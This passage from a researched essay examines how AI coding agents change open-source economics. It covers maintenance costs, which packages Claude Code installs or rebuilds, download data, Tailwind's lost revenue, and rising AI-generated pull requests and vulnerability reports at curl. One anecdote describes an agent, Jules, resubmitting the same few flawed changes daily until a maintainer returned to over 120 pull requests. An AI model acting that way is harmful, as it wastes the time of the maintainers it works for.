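Hashimoto also finds that this way of working makes a maintainer's job easier. He feels less guilty declining a feature request when the requester can have an agent add the feature to a private copy, and he can look through other people's copies for ideas to bring back into Ghostty. Bleasel thinks AI makes the freedom to change open-source code more valuable, because until recently only programmers could make much use of that freedom.

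Hashimoto says that people who use these niche programs also learn about the component inside. Koren and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that someone whose agent picked a component may never learn its name. Both are probably right about different users. A hobbyist who customises a terminal knows who made it, but the clinic's manager doesn't know which components her staff rota software uses.

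Ivar Grimstad works for the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. In *Will AI Kill Open Source?* (2026), he asks why anyone would let AI rewrite functions that open-source projects have already written and verified. He also wants AI to follow shared specifications that come with thorough tests, and recommends Jakarta EE, a set of Java standards for business software that his foundation oversees. This advice also supports the opposing view, because good documentation and tests allowed Cloudflare's agents to copy Next.js so quickly.

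### What a new copy lacks

First drafts of AI-generated code tend to leave out precautions that mature libraries have built up over years. *With AI, it's Cheap to Reinvent. But, Maintenance doesn't go away* (Swanson, 2026) lists several, which the clinic's reminders can illustrate. If a message to the phone company fails, simple code just tries again. A mature library waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay, so that thousands of customers don't all retry at the same instant after an outage. It also makes repeated requests harmless, so a patient whose first reminder did arrive won't get three more. A good agent will add these precautions if asked, but the clinic's manager wouldn't know to ask.

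Faults that nobody has described yet are a bigger problem for new code than those with documented precautions. A database has to cope when two receptionists book the same slot at once, or when the power fails halfway through saving an appointment. Its developers discover many such cases only when users run into them. PostgreSQL's developers have had decades to learn from these discoveries, since its ancestor came out in 1989. The argument for mature components is strongest for storage, payments and encryption, where one mistake can lose a company's data or money.

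AI may shorten the time it takes to find flaws in new code. Aisle's system found twelve flaws in OpenSSL that years of heavy use had not exposed, and people can run the same kind of search on new code. Cloudflare's copy of Next.js is evidence for both sides. It had serious security holes at first, but Cloudflare considered it ready for production within months, which is very quick for a web framework.

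Compatibility is harder to speed up because it depends on other people's work. A company that generates its own web framework, for example, can't use Django's thousands of add-on packages unless it copies Django's interface closely and keeps up with its changes.

A shared component also lets one maintainer fix a flaw for everybody. If 1,000 companies keep private versions instead, each must check its own, and most may never learn that the flaw exists. Agents make each check easy, but a company still needs a reason to run one.

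Companies also want someone to turn to when code fails. Volunteers rarely promise anything, and open-source licences nearly always disclaim warranties, but an active project at least has people who know the code well. Bleasel thinks these people are a large part of what buyers of open-source companies pay for. Although both companies could have copied the code for free, Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that its creator said "makes $0 in revenue", and OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes popular tools for Python programmers.

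### How much of software's cost comes after release

People who warn against rebuilding often say that 60% to 90% of software's cost is maintenance. Smashing Magazine's *Why Web Application Maintenance Should Be More Of A Thing* (2019) credits this range to a Stanford University paper. Most of the studies behind such ranges are much older. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) lists eight figures published between 1979 and 2000, from over 50% to over 90%. Some are shares of total software costs, while others are shares of a company's computing budget or its programmers' time.

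One of the most cited studies of software maintenance is a survey of 487 organisations that began in late 1977. Later writers have quoted its results in conflicting versions, so Jim Bird checked the original book for DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*. Staff spent half their time on maintenance. Of that half, 51% went on improvements, mostly features that customers wanted, 24% on adapting to changes in data, hardware and other software, and 22% on fixing faults. Adaptation and repairs together therefore took less than a quarter of all staff time. A company that didn't want to improve its private component could skip most of the other maintenance work.

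Newer research is scarce. In *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, Minkiewicz gives 65% to 85% as the general belief about the share of cost that comes after release, and notes that there are few studies. O'Reilly's *The 60/60 Rule* puts the average at 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* says that 90% may be too high but that few people would doubt the share is more than half. For software that lasts many years, "more than half" seems a fair reading, and anything more exact would be guesswork.

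Maintenance's share of the total cost also depends on how long a company keeps the software. For the hypothetical company that could build its own component for $2 million and maintain it for $300,000 a year, maintenance is 43% of the total over five years and 60% over ten. If AI cuts the building cost by 90% and leaves the maintenance cost unchanged, maintenance becomes 88% of the five-year total, even though the company spends no more on it than before. So a high share isn't evidence that AI can't make maintenance cheaper too.

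### If common upkeep gets cheaper too

The maintainers of a shared component can also use AI. If it halves the cost of common upkeep, the paying company's contribution falls from $100,000 to $50,000 a year, and its five-year cost falls from $550,000 to $300,000. The table compares this with a private version that costs $200,000 to build.

| Choice over five years | Common upkeep unchanged | Common upkeep halved |
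|---|---|---|
| Share and pay | $550,000 | $300,000 |
| Share and free ride | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Build its own, private upkeep down 50% | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Build its own, private upkeep down 80% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Fall in private upkeep at which building matches paying | 77% | 93% |

If common upkeep halves, an 80% fall in private upkeep no longer makes rebuilding cheaper than paying. Private upkeep would have to fall from $300,000 a year to less than $20,000, and by more than 80% even if the agent built the component for free. If Hashimoto is right that agents make components easier to connect, the $50,000 integration cost will fall too, making rebuilding even harder to justify.

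The same numbers weaken the claim that shared components become more valuable. Before AI, sharing saved the paying company $2.95 million compared with building its own. If AI halves both private and common upkeep, sharing is still clearly the better choice, but it saves the company only $650,000. The component would then need about four and a half times as many such companies using it to save its users as much in total as before. That growth is plausible now that people who can't program can have software made. But many of the new users will have projects like the clinic's staff rota, and will gain far less from a shared database than a company facing a $2 million job.

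When a component is cheaper to rebuild, paying for its upkeep as insurance against collapse is also less worthwhile. If a replacement costs $950,000, spending $250,000 on upkeep is justified as insurance alone only if it lowers the chance of collapse by about 26 percentage points, up from 14 in the original example.

Cheaper upkeep does help in another way, because companies save less by free riding. If a company's share falls from $500,000 to $250,000, and contributing brings it $300,000 worth of influence and good recruits, it now has a reason to pay.

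### The Linux Foundation's survey of companies

Companies that sell products built around open-source code have always had to charge for something other than the code. In a Linux Foundation survey of 225 founders and leaders of such companies, released on 10 November 2026, 72% said AI had a net positive effect and 8% said it had a negative one. Asked about their competitive advantages, 57% named brand recognition and trust.

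The foundation's headline presents this as trust ranking above code, but the other options were enterprise features, integrations and community size, and the first two are largely made of code. Open-source code was also never likely to set a company apart, since competitors could always copy it. The 57% figure fits the idea that trust matters more when code is easy to produce, but the same companies might well have given that answer before coding agents existed.

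Respondents cited internal productivity most often as a benefit of AI (73%), ahead of market expansion (46%) and new ways to make money (39%), according to the announcement as quoted by Slashdot. A company that sells closed software could report the same productivity gain. AI had not led most respondents to change their strategy. Those that did adapt were nearly twice as likely to open more of their core product as to close it, which suggests that Cal.com's decision to close its code was not typical.

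Nearly everyone involved in *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* stood to benefit from favorable findings. The Linux Foundation, which depends on companies that use and sell open-source software, produced the report with Serena, a venture capital firm. One of the three authors is a Serena partner, and the sponsors included Red Hat and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In announcing the previous edition, the Linux Foundation (2025) reported that commercial open-source startups averaged valuations seven times as high as others when they went public, a finding that benefits an investor in such startups.

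The respondents were also judging their own companies. The Linux Foundation's invitation to the *2026 COSS Survey* promised not to ask for identifying information, so they had less reason to boast. The invitation also offered a discount on the foundation's training courses, which probably appealed most to people who already knew the foundation. Chris Aniszczyk of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another sponsor, said the findings "prove that AI isn't a threat" to commercial open source, but founders' opinions of their own businesses are not enough to prove that.

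### More users, same income

A component can become far more useful without its maintainer earning more. Hashimoto says agents choose free, open components more readily than commercial ones, which he thinks puts closed commercial software at a "massive disadvantage". He admits he has no concrete answer to how people should make money from building blocks. If he is right about agents, components spread partly because nobody has to pay for them. Tailwind, one of his examples of rapid growth, lost visitors to its documentation as its use grew.

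Companies with a hosted product are much better placed. Supabase publishes its code and sells hosted databases, and Bleasel reports that AI tools create over 60% of its new databases. These run on Supabase's servers, so the company can charge for them even if no one has read its documentation. The developer advocate at Neon, another database company, used AI to rebuild Neon's control panel in about half a day for around $100, to argue that customers pay for the service behind the panel rather than the panel itself. Agents also make it easier for customers to run open-source software on their own servers, but those customers then have to keep it running.

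The companies in the Linux Foundation survey earned money from support and services (63%), hosted versions (49%) and paid features on top of a free core (43%). The developer who wrote the text-encoding detector behind the clinic's site probably sells none of these. If agents install the detector in ten times as many programs, many more people will benefit, but the developer may still earn nothing.

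Acquisitions such as Anthropic's purchase of Bun pay maintainers, but Bun and Astral make tools for running and managing code, which is close to what the buyers' coding agents do. These deals therefore fit Spolsky's old advice to make complements cheap. Few small libraries have a team worth buying. Their best prospect for funding may be a user so large that it would benefit even if it paid for all the upkeep itself. An AI company whose agents install the same packages for millions of customers could be such a user.

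## Evidence on reuse, user engagement and maintainers' income

An AI company has a reason to pay for shared packages only while its agents keep installing them. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested what Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does when nobody tells it which tools to use. Ong and Vikati published it through Amplifying, which also runs similar private tests for companies that sell developer tools.

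### What Claude Code installs and what it writes

Ong and Vikati set up four small new projects: a project-management site, a data-processing service in Python, an invoicing app and a command-line tool. They made requests such as "add user authentication" or "how do i deploy this?" without naming a product. Leaving out requests that made no sense for a given project, they had 270 combinations of request and project. Three models answered each one three times, giving 2,430 responses, and the researchers restored the project to its original state after every request. Another Claude Code agent then read the responses and found one clear main choice in 2,073 of them.

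In 252 of those cases (12%), Claude Code wrote its own code instead of choosing an existing tool. It did so in 12 of the 20 tool categories, though rarely in some, such as payments (6 of 70 choices). The two categories where custom code clearly led were feature flags (69% of choices), which are switches that turn a feature on for some users, and authentication (48%), which checks who is logging in. The researchers read 50 of the custom answers and judged about 80% to be built from scratch, so the true share was probably closer to 10%.

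Claude Code almost never tried to replace the large shared components. It chose PostgreSQL, SQLite or Supabase in 123 of the 125 database choices, and one of four open-source tools in 170 of the 171 testing choices. Even its custom code often used open-source libraries. For the Python service, Claude Code wrote its own login system every time, but it used the open-source packages passlib and python-jose for the cryptography. The study counts these login systems as custom code because they used no outside login service, but they still add users to both packages.

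Custom code then became more common. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the same requests with two newer models. Claude Fable 5 wrote custom code in 21.4% of its choices and Claude Opus 4.8 in 20.5%, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest share of the three earlier models.

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Fable 5 | Main alternatives to custom code |
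|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flags | 66% | 71% | Hosted services |
| Authentication | 52% | 64% | Hosted services and open libraries |
| Caching (keeping recent results ready for reuse) | 0% | 57% | Redis and open libraries |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 48% | Open libraries |
| Monitoring and error tracking | 12% | 42% | Mostly hosted services |
| Email | 32% | 34% | Hosted services |

Fable 5 produced 163 pieces of custom code. Of these, 106 were for feature flags, authentication, monitoring, email or file storage, where the usual alternative is a paid service. Another 43, about 6% of everything the model chose, were for caching, forms, styling or background jobs, where the alternative is usually open-source code. The division is rough, since some login libraries are open source and some caching is sold as a service, but agents seem to be replacing paid services considerably more often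 than open-source libraries.

Paid services are at a disadvantage to open libraries when an agent can't set up the account they require. In one response, Fable 5 wrote its own login code because Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". This fits Hashimoto's claim that agents prefer free, open components to commercial ones. That preference can hurt open-source funding, because some of the services that agents skip pay for open-source work. Sentry gives maintainers $1 million a year, and its share of the monitoring category fell from 63% in the first study to 47% with Fable 5. Sentry may get some of those customers later, since 11 of the 25 custom monitoring systems came with a note naming it as the upgrade.

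Forms are the best evidence for the view that companies will rebuild software they used to share. React Hook Form, a free library, was the favourite in the first study, but Fable 5 chose custom code more often. Building a form is the kind of small, self-contained job for which Debois stopped looking for libraries.

The studies probably overstate how much agents would rebuild inside a working company. The test projects were nearly empty, and Fable 5 gave the lack of a database and the use of a single process as reasons for building one of its caches. It named Redis as the eventual replacement for all 16 of its custom caches. A company with many servers would need something like Redis from the start, and usually has it already. But the share nearly doubled between models released less than a year apart, and it may have risen again since July.

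OpenAI's Codex also often writes custom code. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Codex with Claude Code in 12 categories. The two agents had the same top choice in seven, and in six of those it was custom code.

Agents also move users from one open project to another. To connect the project-management site to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time and its rival Drizzle 21%. Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. Newer models favoured newer tools in several categories, which is some evidence against the concern that agents would entrench whatever was popular when their training data was collected. But a maintainer who has changed nothing can lose a large source of new users when an AI company releases a model.

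### Software that companies decided not to buy

Surveys of organisations also suggest that building software in-house competes mainly with buying it. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that in a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in mid-2026, 32% said their organisation had passed up a software purchase at least once because coding agents let it make the product or feature itself. The purchase could have been a single feature at a very large company, and the survey doesn't measure how much spending was replaced. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, 18.6% of those who built software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. Far more were writing small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their team (63.0%).

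National spending data show no such shift yet. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US private software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, the government values in-house software by what companies pay their programmers, so the figure wouldn't change if the same programmers produced three times as much with AI.

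None of these sources has data on whether companies have dropped open-source dependencies. A company that builds a screen recorder instead of buying one will probably use an open-source video library, so fewer software purchases could easily mean more reuse of open-source code. This is plausible for most internal tools, but it is an inference from how programmers usually work.

### Downloads as a count of users

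Downloads of shared packages have sped up, whereas they should have slowed if companies were abandoning these packages in large numbers. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits trends to monthly registry data and lets the growth rate change twice, first when ChatGPT appeared and again in February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code. After February 2025, the yearly growth rate rose by about 60 log points on npm and 25 on PyPI (a log point is close to a percentage point when changes are small). Combined with the earlier trends, these estimates imply that downloads on both registries have been more than doubling every year. On Packagist, the registry for PHP, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

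These download figures are good evidence that software still depends on shared packages, but poor evidence of how many people use them. Many projects automatically reinstall every dependency and run their tests each time the code changes. In the first quarter of 2026, developers and their agents sent 80% more batches of changes to public GitHub projects than a year earlier, compared with a usual rise of about 15%. Downloads would therefore have risen sharply even without any new users.

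Software with many GitHub stars can have few downloads, and vice versa. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares toolkits for building AI agents. MetaGPT had 67,500 stars but only 42,000 downloads a month from PyPI. Anthropic's toolkit had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads, largely because other packages depend on it. The paper attributes the high download counts of some other companies' toolkits to automated build systems and cloud deployments.

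*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) tries to distinguish downloads by people from downloads by bots on PyPI by looking at which program made each one. Of the randomly sampled packages for which three months of data were available, only 13,481 of 40,565 (a third) had at least 50 downloads by people in that time, or about four a week. This method would presumably count a coding agent as a person, since the agent runs the same install command as a programmer.

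Download counts can also be too low. Amplifying, which tracks npm downloads of AI tools, points out that the registry doesn't count installs from a cache or mirror. A company with 5,000 programmers may download a package once and serve it internally to everyone.

Early in 2026, Leanware's *Tailwind's AI Crisis* put npm downloads of Tailwind, a tool for styling web pages, at more than 75 million a month. By September, Tailwind's creator was reporting over 110 million installs a week, more than six times that rate. The number of web developers using Tailwind can't have grown nearly that much, because 51% of respondents to a 2025 survey of web developers already used it. Leanware is a consultancy, and the two figures may not cover the same packages. If they do, most of the extra installs must come from automated systems, or from agents starting new projects for people who have never heard of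 Tailwind.

Registry data on new packages conflict with the economic model of Koren and colleagues, in which AI at first leads developers to start more projects without sharing more of them, and developers later share far fewer. Annual growth in new packages on PyPI rose from 1% between late 2022 and early 2025 to 23% afterwards. On crates.io, the Rust registry, it rose from 19% to 123%. The acceleration remains when *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes PyPI projects that had no second release within 90 days and Rust packages with only one version.

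AI has probably reduced the work of packaging and documentation, contrary to the model's assumption. Some of the new packages may also be spam or quickly abandoned, and a second release within 90 days is weak evidence of whether anyone will fix the package in three years. The date of the change is uncertain too, since the best fit is August 2024 for PyPI and August 2025 for crates.io. Still, these findings are evidence against the prediction that AI would have reduced the number of shared packages by now.

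### More downloads without more engagement

Koren's group later ran experiments with six models. Learner reported that packages the models often recommended had large increases in downloads, but that these downloads did not lead to the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

That is what the group's theory predicts for AI-mediated use, and it is more direct evidence than the numbers the January paper took from other sources. It does not show whether maintainers are worse off. If a package's downloads triple while its documentation gets as many visitors as before, engagement per download falls by two-thirds, but the maintainer has lost no visitors and probably no income. The model's long-run result requires direct use itself to fall. A rise in downloads can't establish that, especially when agents and automated tests account for so many of them.

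Open-source projects can still attract engagement when AI writes the code. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, the Craft suite project published 12 applications meant to replace programs such as Photoshop and Excel. At least 61% of the recorded changes credited an AI tool. Within 12 days of the project's start, 2,075 outsiders had filed reports and 876 had proposed changes, according to *The Customer Is the Builder*. However, a free alternative to Photoshop attracts unusual curiosity and its users know they are using it, while a package that a website uses only indirectly, through other packages, has neither advantage.

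Bug reports and proposed changes don't provide income either, so a project could have plenty of engagement and still be short of money. They help a project find faults and future maintainers, but they also take up maintainers' time.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best causal evidence that AI replaces contact between people comes from the question site Stack Overflow. María del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with similar forums whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those forums. Koren and colleagues use this estimate to support their assumption about lost engagement. The comparison matters because new questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022, so a simple before-and-after count would have attributed part of this longer decline to ChatGPT.

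That estimate covers only the start of the decline. Stack Overflow received about 207,000 new questions in March 2014, its peak month, and an average of 112,934 a month in 2022. In September 2026 it received 986, which is 99.1% below the 2022 average.

No one has a comparable causal estimate for the whole fall. AI must explain much of it, since coding agents now answer most of the questions that people used to post. But a forum that loses visitors also tends to lose more, because questions wait longer for an answer and the remaining users have less reason to stay.

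When users asked more questions publicly, maintainers could see where they got stuck, and the public answers saved maintainers from explaining the same thing repeatedly. Koren and colleagues also show that questions about Tailwind fell while its downloads rose. Questions about nearly everything else collapsed too, which makes this weaker evidence about Tailwind in particular.

### How Tailwind lost its customers

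Tailwind, a free framework for building web pages, is the clearest documented case of an open-source project losing income as its use grew. Its creator Adam Wathan's company, Tailwind Labs, earned money from a sponsorship programme and from Tailwind Plus, a collection of more than 500 ready-made page components. Developers came to the website to look something up, noticed the paid components and sometimes bought them.

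By early 2026 this had largely stopped working. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Wathan wrote that visits to the documentation were down about 40% from early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80%. Wathan called the documentation "the only way people find out about our commercial products".

On 6 January 2026 the company laid off three of its four engineers. PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* reported that Wathan disclosed this in a GitHub discussion while turning down a user's proposal to add a version of the documentation formatted for language models. The change would have helped anyone using an agent, but it would also have given them even less reason to visit the site. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reported that the three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained.

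Outside companies then provided the support that Tailwind no longer got from visitors. Tailwind Labs' website already listed Shopify, which makes software for online shops, as a partner when Shopify agreed to buy the company in September 2026. Neither side disclosed the price, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*.

Shopify was one of the first large companies to build with Tailwind, and its products depend on it. Wathan writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the framework will keep its permissive MIT licence and that the same team will continue to maintain it. Existing customers keep access to the paid products, but Tailwind Labs has stopped accepting new customers and no longer intends to grow that business.

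Tailwind's maintainers are therefore now funded by wages from Shopify instead of income from visitors. The project's upkeep is probably more secure than it was in January, but it depends on one employer, which will naturally put its own needs first. If Shopify changes strategy, Tailwind could need new funding again. Few other projects could count on similar support, because few are used both by half of the developers in their field and by a company large enough to hire the whole team.

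### Other explanations for the fall

Wathan, who had seen the accounts, blamed AI. But the fall in traffic is too small to explain the fall in revenue on its own. If both cover the same period, the company kept 60% of its visits but only about 20% of its revenue, so each remaining visit brought in about a third as much as before. Something must also have made visitors less willing to buy.

One likely reason is that AI can now write the kind of components Tailwind was selling. A developer who needs a pricing page can describe it to an agent and have a reasonable version in minutes, so even someone who reads the documentation every day might not pay for them. This problem differs from the one in Koren and colleagues' model, where income falls because users never visit the project. It threatens companies that sell templates, examples and other small pieces of code, but matters much less to projects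 that sell hosting or support.

Tailwind Plus also loses sales to free components. When Ong and Vikati asked Claude Code for ready-made interface components, it chose shadcn/ui, a free set that works with Tailwind, 90% of the time. Each project that uses shadcn/ui adds a Tailwind user who has less need for Tailwind Plus. Human developers were already choosing free components before agents existed, so some of these sales would have been lost anyway.

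Leanware points out that the paid components also came with lifetime licences. Customers paid only once, so revenue depended on finding new ones every month. Such a business can shrink quickly once most interested people have bought, even if they are all satisfied. With a yearly subscription, the same loss of visitors would have reduced revenue much more slowly.

The wider market was also weak. An index of US job advertisements for software developers fell by roughly half between ChatGPT's release and January 2025, according to figures in *The Customer Is the Builder*. Teams that aren't hiring probably start fewer websites and buy fewer components. AI may also have caused some of the decline in job advertisements, but most of the fall from the 2022 peak came before ChatGPT's release.

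The drop in traffic to Tailwind's website may also have had more than one cause. Search Engine Roundtable's *Tailwind CSS Lets Go 75% Of Engineers After 40% Traffic Drop* (2026) links it to AI search, which answers questions on the results page, so readers don't need to click through. Developers who write all their code by hand could stop visiting the site for this reason, and slower adoption of coding agents wouldn't bring those visits back.

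AI is still the best single explanation for such a large fall in income while use of Tailwind was growing. The case supports the claim that AI can reduce a project's income even as its use grows. It is weak evidence for how much income other projects might lose, because Tailwind earned nearly all its income from one product, found its customers in one place, and sold something that language models are good at making.

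### Visitors, wages and spare time

Anthropic's toolkit and chardet, the text-encoding detector, are each downloaded more than 100 million times a month, and AI-mediated use reduces the income of either project only a little. Anthropic pays for its toolkit because programs that use it send paid requests to Anthropic's models, while Dan Blanchard maintains chardet in his spare time.

The Linux kernel is a similar case to Anthropic's toolkit. More known employers contributed to version 7.0 in 2026 than to version 6.15 a year earlier. This is some evidence against the idea that AI is already driving companies away from maintaining their most important shared components, although a company can keep contributing while assigning fewer people.

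Total figures can hide the losses of projects that sell to their visitors, as Tailwind did. Payments through GitHub Sponsors have kept growing, and most commercial open-source companies say AI has helped them, but this wouldn't help a team whose own sales had fallen by 80%. Nobody has counted how many critical projects are in this position. They are probably a minority, because employers pay for a lot of maintenance and volunteers do a lot of it unpaid.

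Volunteer projects could run short of people to succeed their current maintainers even if they lose no income, and download counts can't measure this risk. A better measure would be the number of people each year who send a project their first useful fix and are still contributing a year later.

### Data that would settle each question

To find out whether agents reduce reuse, researchers would need lists of the dependencies in companies' private software. Most programming tools already produce these lists, and companies keep old versions of them. Researchers could follow several hundred applications from 2023 onwards and compare teams that adopted agents early with similar teams that adopted them later. For each dependency a team dropped, they would record whether the team replaced it with another open package, a feature of the programming language, or private code. They should also count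 applications that would not have been built without an agent, because these could raise total reuse even if each application used fewer packages.

Registries could improve their download data at little cost by asking agents and automated test systems to identify themselves when they install something. Maintainers would then know whether new downloads came from people, agents working for people, or repeated runs of the same automated test.

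Maintainers' income is harder to study because the people who have the data mostly keep them private. GitHub hides sponsorship amounts, and few small companies publish their sales. The most useful study would collect monthly income from a few hundred projects, starting before 2023 and divided into wages, sponsorship, grants and sales. It would also need data on documentation visits, first-time contributors and maintainers' working hours. Researchers could measure each project's exposure by regularly asking AI agents to do common jobs and recording what they install, as Amplifying does.

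If AI-mediated use is cutting off maintainers' income, visitor-funded projects that agents often install should lose more visitors and sales than similar projects that agents rarely install. Projects with employed staff should lose little income. If both groups of visitor-funded projects lose sales at the same rate, AI search, weak hiring or free competitors would be more likely causes.

New models can suddenly change which package an agent prefers, so they can be used to test whether agents bring projects income or only downloads. Claude's switch from Prisma to Drizzle should have moved many new projects to Drizzle within months. If agents bring income, Drizzle's sponsorship and sales should have risen after the switch and Prisma's should have fallen. Otherwise, neither project's income should have changed much. Drizzle was presumably gaining popularity already, which may be why the newer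 model chose it, so one pair of projects wouldn't be enough. But AI companies now release models every few months, and a researcher with income records could compare dozens of such switches.

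## Evidence on whether AI makes maintenance cheaper or dearer

A maintainer with a steady income is still worse off if the job takes twice as many hours. Koren and colleagues' predictions depend partly on whether AI changes how many hours maintenance takes. Maintainers use AI to write patches and sort reports, but people outside the project also use it to send them more submissions than they have time to read.

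### Cheap to send, slow to judge

On GitHub, someone who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. The effort of writing a plausible change used to limit the number of pull requests. *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome* (2025), an essay by a maintainer of the forum software Discourse, points out that AI has made code easy to generate but not to review. A reviewer still has to work out what the change does, whether it fits the rest of the design and whether the project can maintain it.

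Vulnerability reports are harder to put off, because ignoring a real one leaves users exposed. The cost to maintainers has two parts:

hours per accepted fix = T ÷ p + F

Here T is the average time it takes to judge one report, p is the share of reports that lead to a fix, and F is the time needed to write, document and release the fix. If T is two hours and one report in twenty is real, maintainers spend 40 hours on judging for each fix. Their total workload also depends on how many reports arrive:

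total hours = number of reports × (T + p × F)

If AI makes reports better but also far more numerous, hours per fix can fall while total hours rise.

In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The checking time is the vendor's estimate, not a record of hours worked. But half an hour is short for curl, where Stenberg says a report takes hours or days.

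Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. He said some projects were now getting hundreds at a time. By November, researchers were sending record numbers of private vulnerability reports through GitHub, according to Evans' *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (2026).

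Even a maintainer's own AI agent can submit too many pull requests. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* describes a maintainer who left an agent called Jules running on two small projects during a cruise and came home to more than 120 pull requests. They contained about five distinct changes, which Jules had resubmitted every day. The changes addressed real problems, but none was quite right.

### Pull requests to 294 popular projects

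*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues), published in July 2026, tested whether projects' records support complaints about AI-generated contributions. The study used 1.22 million pull requests and 822,000 issues (public bug reports and requests) from January 2023 to December 2025. These came from 294 GitHub projects, all with at least 5,000 stars and regular outside contributions. The data exclude accounts labelled as bots.

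Afroz and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to project what the 2025 figures would have been if nothing had changed, and compared the projection with the actual figures.

| Contributors | Weekly pull requests compared with projection | Share merged compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 520 more (+6.8%) | −1.1% |
| Recurring | 497 more (+6.9%) | −3.5% |
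| One-time | 25 more (+5.8%) | −18.2% |

The 18% fall for one-time contributors is the most striking result. Projects merged about 40% of their pull requests instead of about half. But these contributors sent only about 450 pull requests a week to all 294 projects combined. About 50 more of these went unmerged each week than expected, which is an average of one per project every five or six weeks.

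Recurring contributors sent about 95% of the extra pull requests. At Kibana, Elastic's data-display tool, the average number of pull requests per week rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase is about a third as large as the total excess in the study, and much of it presumably came from Elastic's own staff. The averages therefore don't seem to reflect a large influx of new contributors, although some projects may have had one.

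In the table, the share merged fell by less overall than it did for either group, which shouldn't happen when the mix of contributors has hardly changed. The researchers made a separate projection for each row, and these projections evidently aren't fully consistent with each other, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

Afroz and colleagues could not observe who used AI and had no comparison group of projects that AI had not affected, so anything else that changed in 2025 would also show up in their results. As a check, they pretended the change had come in January 2024. This test showed no false effect for pull requests but did show one for issues, so the issue results deserve less trust. Fewer merges don't necessarily mean worse code, because overworked maintainers may leave good pull requests waiting.

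The researchers also asked 229 open-source practitioners which remedies they would probably adopt. The most popular were stricter automated tests (73%) and closing suspicious submissions without review (71%). Only 34% would probably bring in more people to sort submissions. Afroz and colleagues worry that projects will protect maintainers' time by shutting out the newcomers who might one day replace them.

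### curl after the bug bounty

The study's data end just before the biggest change in security reports, which Stenberg has documented at curl. Curl began offering a bug bounty, a reward for finding security flaws, in April 2019. In September 2025 it was getting three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). A team of seven judged them, and each report could take from hours to several days.

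By then AI had made it easy to write a convincing report of a bug that didn't exist. Stenberg's slides show one that describes a made-up function and a crash that never happened. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to about 5% by July 2025. Curl stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

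Most of the bogus reports soon stopped, but the total number of reports kept rising. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), written in April, said the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% to 16%. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from figures published by Stenberg and by Afroz and colleagues.

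| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Reports judged per confirmed flaw | Confirmed flaws per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 1.7 | about 15% | 6 or 7 | about 1 |
| Mid-2025 | 3 to 4 | about 5% | 20 | less than 1 |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 | 15% to 16% | 6 or 7 | about 5 |

The last figure fits curl's publications, since in May the project expected to pass 30 published vulnerabilities before the year was half over.

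Ending the reward probably discouraged some bad reports. But better AI models must explain much of the improvement, because people from 27 other projects, including Django, Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trends.

If each report took as long to judge in 2026 as in 2025, the time spent judging reports per confirmed flaw fell by about two-thirds. Stenberg says better reports take longer to judge, so the actual drop was smaller. Carefully testing an obscure but plausible fault presumably takes longer than checking that a made-up function doesn't exist. The team also had twice as many reports to judge and about six times as many confirmed flaws to deal with.

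Besides fixing each confirmed flaw, the team has to find out when it first appeared, write a public advisory and agree on details with whoever reported it. Curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, and Stenberg then needed 55 separate patches to adapt the fixes for three older versions, according to his *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*.

Security reports delayed other maintenance. In Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, he said he had been too busy with them to review and merge proposed changes, and had apologised for the delay. His wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The curl project then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*.

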